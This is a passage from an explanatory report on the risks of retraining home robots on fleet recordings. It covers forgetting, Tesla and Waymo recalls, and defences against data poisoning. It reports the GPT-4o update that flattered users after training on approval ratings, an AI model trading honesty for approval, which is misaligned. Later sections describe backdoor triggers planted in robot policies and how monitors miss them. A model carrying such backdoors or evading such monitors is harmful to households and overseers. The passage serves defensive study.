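Some of this adaptation is harmless. People already choose plates to suit their dishwashers, and a family may be glad to give up a rug for clean floors. Adaptation becomes a problem when the maker treats the recordings as evidence of what people want. Few requests to fold sheets could mean that few families care about it, or that most have given up asking.

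Perdomo and colleagues' theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This may not hold in homes, because families remember what earlier versions did. If a robot breaks a favourite glass after an update, the family may stop asking it to help with the washing-up, and may not start again when the maker restores the old version. No study of home robots appears to have measured how much owners adapt in these ways or how long the changes last.

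### Training on approval

The best-documented case of training on users' approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

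Automated evaluations had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

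OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. But research on chatbot conversations gives another reason for caution. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users seldom praised an answer, and that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. People often praised the chatbot for going along with something it should have refused. Using the content of users' complaints to improve a model helped it on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

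An owner's rating of a robot would have similar gaps. A robot that pushes toys under the sofa makes the room look tidy quickly, and an owner who glances in from the hall may approve. A robot that waits for a crawling baby to move away takes longer and may get a worse rating for it. If training rewards approval, these honest ratings favour hiding the toys over waiting for the baby in every home where the owner doesn't look under the sofa or see the baby.

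## How retraining can fail some homes, and what car fleets show

A fleet's recordings also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Later customers live in different homes from the first ones, the seasons change, and the maker revises the robot. Retraining is supposed to keep up with these changes, but an update can also make the robot worse at something it used to do well. This may happen in too few homes to lower the average performance the maker tracks.

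Nobody appears to have measured these failures in a fleet of home robots. The best evidence on lost skills comes from laboratories and simulators. The best evidence on faults that reach a whole fleet at once comes from self-driving cars, which are the largest fleets whose makers retrain on what the machines record.

### New customers, seasons and hardware

People who pay $20,000 for a first-generation robot probably have more floor space than later buyers of a cheaper version, and they may be more patient with the robot. A policy trained on their recordings has few examples of work in a narrow kitchen where three people are cooking. Wang and colleagues say more generally that deployment is "not a fixed test distribution", because new homes and users keep bringing new objects, preferences and rare failures.

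If the maker trains mainly on recent recordings, the policy may be unprepared for the next season. Recordings from August to October show T-shirts and bright rooms, but in December the robot has to deal with wool jumpers, wet boots in the hall and a house that is dark by late afternoon.

The right action can change even when the scene stays the same. A couple may be happy for the robot to leave scissors on the coffee table until their baby learns to stand. A robot retrained on the older episodes, which were correctly labelled as successes at the time, then learns to leave scissors within the baby's reach.

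When a maker moves a camera or softens the robot's fingertips, the same camera image calls for a slightly different movement. If the maker has sold 2,000 robots of the first version and 18,000 of the second, and owners use them equally, the first version supplies only 10% of the new data. Owners of the first version depend on a policy trained mostly on data from robots unlike theirs. Their robots are also older and have looser joints.

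Heavy users have the most influence. Of 100 homes, 20 might record 60 episodes a week each and the other 80 only five. Those 20 homes would supply 1,200 of the 1,600 episodes, or 75%. The maker could give every home equal weight instead, but one episode from a light user would then count as much as twelve from a heavy user. A hostile household could then gain influence by recording very little except its poisoned episodes.

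### Forgetting old skills

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. The same weights control every task, and training changes them to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples include no fitted sheets, nothing in the training prevents a change that ruins the robot's ability to fold them.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on real robots. The researchers used human demonstrations to teach a VLA called π0.5 a series of five single-arm tasks, one after another, then repeated the experiment with five two-arm tasks. The tasks included stacking, hanging and folding clothes. Scores are out of 100 and give credit for partly finished attempts.

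| Training method | Final score, one arm | Final score, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with some old episodes mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

The forgetting was severe. The policy averaged 99 on the first four single-arm tasks when it had just learned each one, but 18 after it had learned the fifth, including a zero on the second task.

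Mixing in old episodes, known as *experience replay*, solved the problem in this experiment. Keeping 2% of the episodes prevented any average loss on earlier tasks, while keeping 0.2% left a loss of about 9 points. The policy also had to train on the old episodes often enough. When only 5% of the training batches came from them, it lost 21 points on earlier tasks.

An earlier simulation study, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), had more encouraging results. It compared large pretrained VLAs with small policies trained from scratch. When training replayed 2% of the old data, success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for the VLAs and 40 to 50 for the small policies. But the VLAs still needed replay. On one set of tasks, a VLA called π0 lost about 70 points on average without replay, and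 none when training replayed a fifth of the old data. A little extra training quickly restored the lost skills, so the network had probably kept much of what it needed for them. In a family's home, though, the maker would have to notice the loss before it could restore the robot's skills this way.

Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why simulations may underestimate forgetting. The simulated tasks resemble one another, and the models may have seen them during pretraining. Some studies also prepare the data using statistics from all the tasks, including ones the robot has not yet reached.

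In both experiments, however, the data for one task stops completely before the next task begins. A home fleet sends back a mix of chores every week, so common skills should be fairly safe. The skills most at risk are those that drop out of the recent data, such as folding winter clothes, using the first version of the gripper, or doing chores that owners have given up requesting.

Reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting either. Some researchers had reported that it causes much less forgetting than imitation, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that models which handle images and text still forgot badly on a more varied set of reasoning tasks. For VLAs, *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) attributes forgetting largely to gradual drift in how the network links images, instructions and actions.

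Learning While Deploying, the 16-robot system, also used replay. During live learning, Wang and colleagues added a second protection by freezing the part of the policy that processes images and language and updating only the part that produces movements. They did not report how well the policy kept skills outside its eight tasks.

Replay protects a skill only while the maker still has recordings of it. If the few households with stairlifts ask the maker to delete their recordings, the policy may gradually lose the ability to work around stairlifts.

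### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose an update raises the success rate from 90% to 94% in 95% of homes and lowers it from 80% to 60% in the other 5%. The average before the update is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% = 89.5%

and afterwards it is

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 60% = 92.3%

The maker sees an average improvement of 2.8 points, but in a fleet of 10,000 homes, 500 families now have a robot that fails twice as often as before. With a four-point gain in all the other homes, the success rate in those 500 could fall by up to 76 points before the average stopped rising.

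If the 500 homes then ask for half as many chores, the average success rate per episode rises further, to 93.1%.

Losses like these are unlikely to fall on homes at random. The 500 homes may all have the older gripper, or dark floors, or a resident who uses a wheelchair and keeps everything on low shelves. The maker can find such a group only if it records the feature the homes share. If that feature is a disability, the maker has to collect sensitive information about the people the robot is failing.

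### One mistake in every home

Human cleaners don't all make the same mistakes. If one cleaner in 100 doesn't know that a popular kind of pan can't go in the dishwasher, about 100 of every 10,000 households with that pan will end up with a ruined one. Robots that share a policy will tend to all make the mistake or all avoid it. If an update has a 1% chance of introducing the mistake, the expected number of ruined pans is still 100, but the actual number will probably be either zero or 10,000.

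This matters more for injuries than for pans. A maker can handle a few unrelated accidents at a time by investigating each one and improving the policy, but a shared fault can hurt many people before anyone finishes investigating the first case. The risk is greatest if the situation that triggers the fault is common or occurs everywhere on the same day, as with Halloween costumes.

A shared policy also allows one good correction to fix every robot that uses it. Car fleets provide evidence on how quickly corrections spread and how well they work.

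### How Tesla and Waymo learn from their cars

Tesla's customers own their cars, and either drive them or supervise the software while it drives. The company can't upload everything the cameras record. In a June 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, explained how it chooses what to collect. Engineers write *triggers*, which are conditions that make a car save a short clip, such as a mismatch between radar and camera readings or a driver braking hard. Tesla labels the clips, retrains the network and sends it back to the cars to find more failures. For a project on judging distance and speed with cameras alone, the team used 221 triggers and collected about a million clips.

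The new network first runs in *shadow mode*, making predictions from live images in the customer's car without controlling anything. If its output conflicts with what the driver or the released software does, the car can save a clip. Tesla went through seven rounds of this in the project Karpathy described.

Shadow mode lets a maker try a new version on thousands of roads without endangering anyone. But because the new version isn't steering, the test doesn't show what its decisions would lead to. Shadow mode would be less informative in a home, where two policies can choose different hands to pick up a cup and both be right. Triggers also miss any kind of trouble that no engineer thought to look for.

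Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, owns its cars and runs them as driverless taxis. It had about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026, compared with nearly 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Recordings from Waymo's taxis mostly show its own software driving. In December 2025 Waymo described how a learned critic picks out poor driving from these recordings. Other software generates better alternatives to train on, and Waymo tests the retrained software in simulation before releasing it.

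A home robot can learn from owners' and operators' corrections, like a Tesla, or from its own attempts, like a Waymo. NEO and its competitors would probably do both.

### Human habits in the training data

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because Full Self-Driving could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Engineers had programmed the rolling stop as a feature, and Tesla fixed the problem by switching it off. The recall is therefore not an example of software picking up bad habits from drivers, although people sometimes cite it as one.

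The risk of learning the habit came later, in 2024, when Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a network trained on clips of human drivers. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, staff graded the clips during the network's development, and Musk told them to choose what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Isaacson also reports that more than 95% of human drivers creep through stop signs instead of stopping completely.

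Grading clips for good driving may not remove a habit that good drivers share. To teach complete stops, Tesla would have to look for the few drivers who make them, or add a rule. Isaacson's account is good evidence that rolling stops were common in the source material, but it doesn't show how often a released version rolled through a stop sign because of them. Home demonstrations will contain similar habits, since plenty of competent cooks leave a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove.

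Tesla may also have learned more from some drivers than from others. Electrek (2024) summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymous. They said that Tesla meticulously scrutinised clips from Musk's own cars, and gave data from high-profile drivers such as YouTubers "VIP" treatment when looking for problems to fix. Electrek's writer had already suspected that Tesla trained mostly on west coast roads, because the software seemed to work slightly better there.

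This is testimony about priorities, and nobody has published a comparison of how the software drives on favoured and ordinary routes. Home-robot makers will have the same incentive to favour some places, because a failure in the chief executive's kitchen or in a popular video gets attention quickly. If the maker then collects extra episodes from those homes, the policy improves most where the public is most likely to see it, and reviews will overstate how well it works elsewhere.

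### An update that made Waymos pass school buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, publishes the reports that companies file when they recall vehicles. The most useful of these for understanding updates is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo explains why its cars drove past stopped school buses.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way, and the car set off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

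The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and there were no collisions.

Engineers chose the older feature. The change in prediction may have come from retraining, but Waymo did not state in the recall report whether it did, or whether fleet data were involved. Still, the case shows that changing one part of a system can make a harmless rule elsewhere dangerous. For example, a home robot could have a rule that it must move out of people's way. After an update, it might wrongly predict that a frail man holding its arm wants to walk past, and move away from him.

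The update seems not to have been enough. On 9 November NHTSA began examining whether it had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving school buses in Austin, Texas.

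### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows how a weakness shared across a fleet appears in several places at once. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reports five events on 19 April 2026 in which its cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

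Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so the weakness did not come from one bad update. Recognising cones is normally learned, while the priority given to different hazards could be learned or written by engineers. Waymo's description doesn't make clear which was at fault.

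Waymo's cars again entered closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company filed two more recalls days later. They covered all 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed lanes, and the other was because cars did not stay stopped for police officers' hand signals.

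A single event can be enough for a recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding. The immediate problem was how the car responded to the water it had detected, but Waymo did not say whether training or a written rule had produced that response.

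### Investigations of Tesla

The causes are even less clear at Tesla. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after reports that some had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software failed to recognise the state of a traffic light.

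A year later, NHTSA agreed to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 such cars and lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence. Neither case is tied to a particular update. Human drivers often speed near schools, so a network could have learned to speed by imitating them. The network could also have missed a sign or used an outdated map.

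None of these public records traces a fault to training on fleet recordings. That is weak evidence that such training is safe, because companies rarely disclose how they trained the part that failed. The records do show that a fault can affect every car with the same software, and that a company with skilled engineers and good data can release a correction that doesn't work well enough.

### Why homes are harder to monitor

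A red light means the same thing in Phoenix and Austin, so makers can use clips from one city to train cars for the other, and anyone watching can recognise a violation. Households disagree about what counts as correct. One family wants its knives in a drawer, while another wants them on a high magnetic strip because of a toddler. If the maker pools both families' corrections, the policy may learn whichever preference is more common and perform worse in the other home. More data will not resolve the conflict unless the policy's inputs distinguish one home from the other.

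Home robots also differ from cars in who corrects them. Tesla's drivers have passed a driving test, though they may still roll through stop signs. Guiding a robot's arm requires no licence, so a seven-year-old might do it.

Outsiders helped expose the school-bus fault. Police ticketed Waymo's cars, and Austin's school district is a party to the federal investigation. In a home, usually only the residents see what happened. Each of the 500 families in the earlier example would think its robot was unreliable, and none could tell that the same update had affected the others.

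US regulators also require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the federal records but note that the records' redactions limit what the public can learn.

Home robots would probably come under the more general law on consumer products. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and European law has required makers to report serious accidents since December 2024. Regulators might therefore learn of a burn or a broken hip. But companies would not have to report that a robot had become worse at fetching a wheelchair user's glasses, even if the same update had caused the problem in hundreds of homes.

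## Limiting, testing and reversing what fleet data can change

A maker has several chances to stop a bad recording from changing how its robots behave: before the recording leaves the home, when the maker picks training episodes, during training, and when it tests and releases the new policy. Few defences help with consent, poisoning and drift at once, and some reduce one risk but increase another.

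### Before a recording leaves the home

The robot's software can discard all or part of an episode before anything reaches the maker. This *on-device filtering* is mainly a privacy measure, because nobody can leak or subpoena a recording that the maker never had.

Filtering episodes before upload does little against a hostile household, which can stage a scene that passes the filter. It can also skew the data. Suppose two homes each record 100 episodes a week, and their robots upload only those with nobody in view. In the home of a family of five, someone is in view during 80 episodes. In the home of a person who lives alone and works in an office, someone is in view during 20. The maker receives 20 episodes from the family's home and 80 from the other, so the policy gets less practice in the more crowded home.

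To detect altered recordings, the maker can give each robot a secret key in a protected chip. The robot signs each finished episode with the key, and the maker's server can then check that this robot produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. Bühler and Schutera, who edited their poisoned episodes after recording them, argue that open-source robotics should treat the origin of datasets as a "first-class concern".

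However, a signature proves only where a recording came from. If an owner steers the arm into a glass and reports a success, the robot signs a recording that is genuine but has a false label. Someone who takes over the robot's computer can also get a signature for an invented episode. Signing also reduces privacy because it ties every episode to one robot. That helps the maker find recordings a family wants deleted, but makes it harder to call the recordings anonymous.

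### Caps and anomaly checks

Capping the number of episodes each household can contribute limits the influence of attackers and heavy users. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 homes supplied 75% of the episodes. A cap of 20 episodes per home per week would lower their share to 50%, but the maker would throw away half of all episodes.

Caps on each home's episodes work better if they also apply to each chore. If one home supplies 30 of the week's 300 episodes of descaling a kettle, a limit of three would cut its share from 10% to about 1%. But Bühler and Schutera needed only three poisoned episodes in their small dataset, and no practical cap would prevent an attack that small.

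Anomaly checks compare an episode with others of the same chore and set aside the unusual ones. Some poisoned episodes should be easy to find, such as those in the smolVLA experiment, which repeated a single camera frame for 15 seconds while the recorded action never changed. Bühler and Schutera leave such auditing to future work and ask how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect as datasets grow.

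Suppose a fleet sends 300,000 one-minute episodes a week, 30 of them poisoned, and a check flags 90% of the poisoned episodes and 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 27 poisoned episodes and about 3,000 clean ones. Watching them would take about 50 hours instead of 5,000 for the whole set, and strangers would see inside far fewer homes.

The legitimate episodes that a check flags will tend to come from unusual homes, such as a wheelchair user's. If the maker discards flagged episodes automatically, the policy will get worse in those homes.

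### Tracing a behaviour to the episodes behind it

*Data attribution* estimates how each training example affects what a model does. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results, but *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing robot training data, notes that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. *Influence functions* instead estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight.

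Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted them to robots that learn from demonstrations. The influence of a demonstration ξ on the policy's performance is

−∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) describes how the error on that demonstration changes with the policy's weights, and ∇J describes how the policy's expected success changes with them. H is the curvature of the total training error, which is needed to calculate how far the weights would move if the demonstration counted for more. A positive result means the demonstration helps.

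No formula links the weights to whether a book falls off a shelf, so the researchers had to estimate ∇J by running the policy. They scored each attempt +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, then estimated which demonstrations had made the robot's actions in that attempt more likely. Demonstrations that contributed mainly to failed attempts got low scores.

In one test, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the motion for an uncovered book appeared more often with a white background. The policy learned to rely partly on the background and succeeded in only 44% of trials with a white one. When the researchers removed the demonstrations with the worst scores, success rose to 84%. The white background acted like an accidental backdoor trigger, so scoring demonstrations may also help trace deliberate triggers.

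In another test, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the box being slid and the rest showed it being lifted. After the researchers changed the box's weight distribution, sliding failed every time. Choosing demonstrations by influence raised success from zero to between 84% and 88%. A rival method, which favours predictable demonstrations, rated the lifting ones lower because they varied more, and the policy kept sliding the box. A maker that screens for consistent-looking data could make the same mistake.

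Attribution traces failures seen in trials, so it can't reveal a backdoor if nobody has shown the policy the trigger. It is more useful after an incident, provided the maker still has the recordings. Agia and colleagues used 25 trials for each real task and only 120 to 160 demonstrations, and scoring the demonstrations took about as much computation as training the policy. They scored each demonstration separately, which may miss poisoned episodes that do harm only in combination.

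### Limiting influence during training

A maker can compute a separate change to the policy's weights from each home's recordings, then combine the changes. Suppose nine homes would each raise a weight by about 1, and a tenth, hostile home would lower it by 50. The average change is −4.1, so one home reverses the update. The median is about 1, as is the *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

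Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, explain the difference between the mean and the median using the *breakdown point*, the share of values an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because a single value is enough, and 50% for the median. But data from an honest household with unusual needs can look just like an attacker's. If only one home in ten has a stairlift, taking the median may discard what recordings from those homes could teach the policy.

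Another defence is to mix a fixed, trusted dataset into every retraining round, which caps the share of training examples that come from the fleet. This mainly protects against drift and, like replaying old episodes, against forgetting. Like other clean data, it gives little protection against backdoors. The trusted data also goes out of date, and the people recorded in it need to have consented to long-term use.

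With *differential privacy*, training caps the size of each household's contribution and adds random noise, so that for any possible outcome

P(outcome with the household's data) ≤ eᵋ · P(outcome without it) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much one household's data can change the probability of any training outcome. The outcome could be that the policy obeys a hidden trigger or that somebody can extract a carer's face from it, so one mechanism covers both poisoning and memorisation. The maker sets the limit by choosing ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a household could raise a 0.1% risk to at most about 0.27%. If ten households cooperate, the maximum increase becomes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the guarantee no longer limits that risk.

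The maker also has to treat all of a household's episodes as one contribution. If the guarantee covers only single episodes, a home that sends 250 of them counts as 250 separate contributors.

The noise makes the policy worse. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the same noise setting lowered the average score by about 10% for a simulated running robot and by 30% in the video game Breakout. The loss in a home would probably be largest for rare chores, because the noise easily hides patterns that appear in only a few households' data.

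### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence against poisoning in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The maker trains a separate model on each group of recordings, as in the unlearning method SISA, and combines their outputs by vote. This guarantees that a poisoned example can corrupt only the model whose group contains it.

Suppose a maker divides 10,000 homes into 21 groups of about 476. In one situation, 15 models vote to leave a knife where it is and 6 vote to pick it up. An attacker who corrupts one group can move at most one vote from the winning side to the other, which shrinks the lead by two.

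| Corrupted groups | Leave the knife | Pick it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |

At least five groups must be corrupted to change the decision. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which applied the method to policies, gives the general rule that the lead must be more than twice the number of corrupted models for the decision to hold.

COPA assigns each episode to a group separately, but the maker of a home fleet should keep each household's episodes in one group. If one household's 30 episodes were spread at random over 21 groups, they would reach about 16 of them. Even with each household kept in one group, the guarantee in this example covers only four hostile homes in 10,000. Renting five NEO robots for a month would cost about $2,500, and if the maker assigned homes to groups at random, the five would land in different groups about 60% of the time. They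 might still fail, because the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one bad home completely controls its group's model.

Using more groups would raise the limit, but each model would learn from fewer homes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is proportional to the total amount of data divided by the amount one model needs. If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence when the models learn efficiently, and improving it requires models that need less data.

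The number of inserted images that a guarantee can withstand depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images when the task was to recognise handwritten digits, but against only nine when it was to classify small colour photographs.

Training several models that vote can take less time than training one large model. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used smaller models for smaller groups of training data. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. For a robot, that delay matters more than the training time, because it needs its next movement within a fraction of a second.

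COPA works where a policy chooses from a short list of actions, as in a video game. A robot arm's commands are continuous, so 21 models will almost never propose exactly the same movement, and there is no majority to count. Rounding doesn't solve this, because even 16 settings for each of seven joints give about 268 million combinations.

A median can replace the vote when the output is a single number. Suppose 18 of 21 models output a speed below a safe limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd's result implies that an attacker could corrupt any seven models without pushing the median above the limit, because at least 11 of the 21 speeds would still be below it.

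Taking the median of each part of a movement separately can fail, just as averaging can. Suppose three models steer the hand around a cup, one 10 centimetres to the left, one 10 centimetres to the right and one 10 centimetres over the top. The median sideways movement and the median lift are both zero, so the hand hits the cup.

Voting therefore suits decisions such as whether to pick up a knife, stop or ask for help. A maker could use voting for those decisions and a single policy for movement, but that policy could still be poisoned.

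In the game Freeway, Liu and colleagues' differential privacy method could guarantee that performance would fall by less than half with up to 7.17% of episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Unlike COPA, differential privacy also works for continuous movement. But the guarantee still allows performance to fall by almost half, which is little protection when a robot is carrying something dangerous, such as a hot pan.

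### Tests, gradual release and rollback

Trials in homes that supplied no training data show whether a new policy works beyond the homes it was trained on. The maker needs separate results for each type of home, because an overall average can hide worse performance in some of them. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% takes at least 50 attempts with each version of the policy. Testing ten chores in each of 20 types of home would therefore take at least 10,000 attempts with every new policy.

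A gradual release limits the damage from whatever the trials miss. If an update makes the robot ruin a popular kind of pan, releasing it to 100 homes first would ruin at most about 100 pans instead of 10,000. But a week without accidents in 100 homes does not rule out rarer ones. If the update injured someone in 3% of homes each week, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in the first 100 homes that week. A random 100 homes would also include only about five from a group that makes up 5% of customers, so the maker should deliberately include more homes from that group. A gradual release also delays any safety fixes in the update for the homes that have to wait.

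*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. A robot maker would also have to deal with the episodes recorded while the bad version was running, since retraining on them could bring the fault back. Labelling every episode with the policy version that produced it would let the maker exclude the bad version's episodes. If the fault is a backdoor, the previous version may contain it too.

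Keeping old versions also conflicts with deletion. If a carer's recordings entered training in round 3 and the maker removed their influence in round 40, the 37 versions from rounds 3 to 39 still depend on them. A maker that honours deletion requests therefore has to discard every version that depends on deleted recordings, which may be most of its recent ones.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because a poisoned policy works normally until the trigger appears. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) poisoned policies for two commercial robot arms by altering five demonstrations. On two tasks, the arms succeeded in eight to ten of every ten trials without the trigger and carried out the attacker's behaviour in eight to ten of every ten with it. Bühler and Schutera compared their policy's movements with 80 recordings it had not trained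 on. The errors were about the same with and without poisoning, so a test on stored data would have missed the backdoor too.

A robot maker can't test every possible trigger. Testing each pairing of 1,000 household objects with 1,000 phrases once would take a million trials.

### Detecting and repairing backdoors in VLAs

Because tests before release are likely to miss a backdoor, researchers have built monitors that check for signs of one while the robot is working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for abnormal patterns inside the policy and finds the part of the camera image that causes them. In the paper's own simulations, the monitor caught 3,989 of 4,000 attempts with a trigger and raised no false alarms in 4,000 without one.

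Later tests were much less favourable. *TMT* (2026) introduced a different monitor and compared it with TrustVLA on three attacks, fitting each monitor to normal recordings of three simulated tasks and testing it on seven other tasks.

| Effect of the attack | Caught by TrustVLA | False alarms | Caught by TMT | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails its task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
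| Robot pursues the attacker's goal | 18% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| Robot opens its gripper | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

TMT's designers ran the comparison, and Fu and colleagues claim only that their defense handles visual triggers, whereas the gripper attack also uses a word. Still, the results show that a defense's success against one attack does not reliably predict its success against another. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) similarly reports that an outlier check on actions caught 96–98% of earlier backdoors but only 1–18% of newer ones.

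On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered attempt at two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms. A general-purpose anomaly detector did equally well, so those tasks may have been easy. False alarms would matter more in homes. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 30 chores a week would stop needlessly two or three times, and its owner might well switch the monitor off.

After an alarm, TrustVLA fills in the suspicious part of the image to match its surroundings. On a real robot, a visible trigger reduced success on two tasks to 1 in 30 each. The repair raised success to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other, close to the 17 and 28 that the same policy achieved without a trigger. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on either attack.

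Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor by training the policy further on clean demonstrations, but the attack still worked in three or four of five trials. With a filter that removes suspicious objects from the background, the robot completed its task in all five. The filter barely slowed the robot, but it relies on the trigger not being on anything the robot has to handle.

The TMT paper also tests a way to repair the policy itself, by training a copy to act the same with the trigger in view as the original did without it. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to 92–96%. The repair requires examples of the trigger, so a maker could use it only after identifying the trigger.

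### When privacy hides an attack

In *federated learning*, recordings stay in the home, and the maker receives only the changes to the weights that training on those recordings would produce. The maker's reviewers therefore cannot watch the recordings, and a break-in at the maker does not expose a store of home videos.

Federated learning doesn't prevent poisoning. Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, studied federated learning in search engines that learn from users' clicks. The study tested attacks in which 10% to 40% of participants were hostile, and defences such as combining participants' updates by median or trimmed mean. A robot maker could reject a strange update, but could not watch the episode behind it to see whether the cause was sabotage or an unusual kitchen.

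Stronger privacy makes it harder to limit the effect of poisoned updates. Someone may be able to reconstruct rough images from a robot's updates, so a maker might use encryption that reveals only the sum of all the updates. The maker then can't take a median, which requires the individual values.

One compromise is to combine updates from homes in small batches. If 10,000 homes are split into batches of 50, the maker sees only the 200 batch totals and can take their median. The maker can't see any single home's update, and five homes sending malicious updates can corrupt at most five totals.

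Deleting raw recordings creates a similar problem. If the maker deletes all recordings after 30 days and a trigger comes to light six months after the poisoned episodes entered training, it can't trace the behaviour to its source. Being able to do so would mean keeping six months of recordings from thousands of families' homes.

The maker could delete the video but keep a log of which household's episodes went into each training round, with their labels and policy versions. The log would show whose data to leave out when retraining, but not what happened in front of the camera. Wang proposes a related method that removes a participant's influence using stored updates instead of raw data, although those updates may reveal private details.

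The maker could also keep encrypted recordings for a limited time and open them only after a serious incident, with approval from two people in different departments. Households and bystanders would still have to agree. Or the robot could keep the recordings at home and ask its owner to share a clip when something goes wrong. A hostile owner would refuse, but the maker could then exclude that home's contributions without seeing them.

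### Paying households to record

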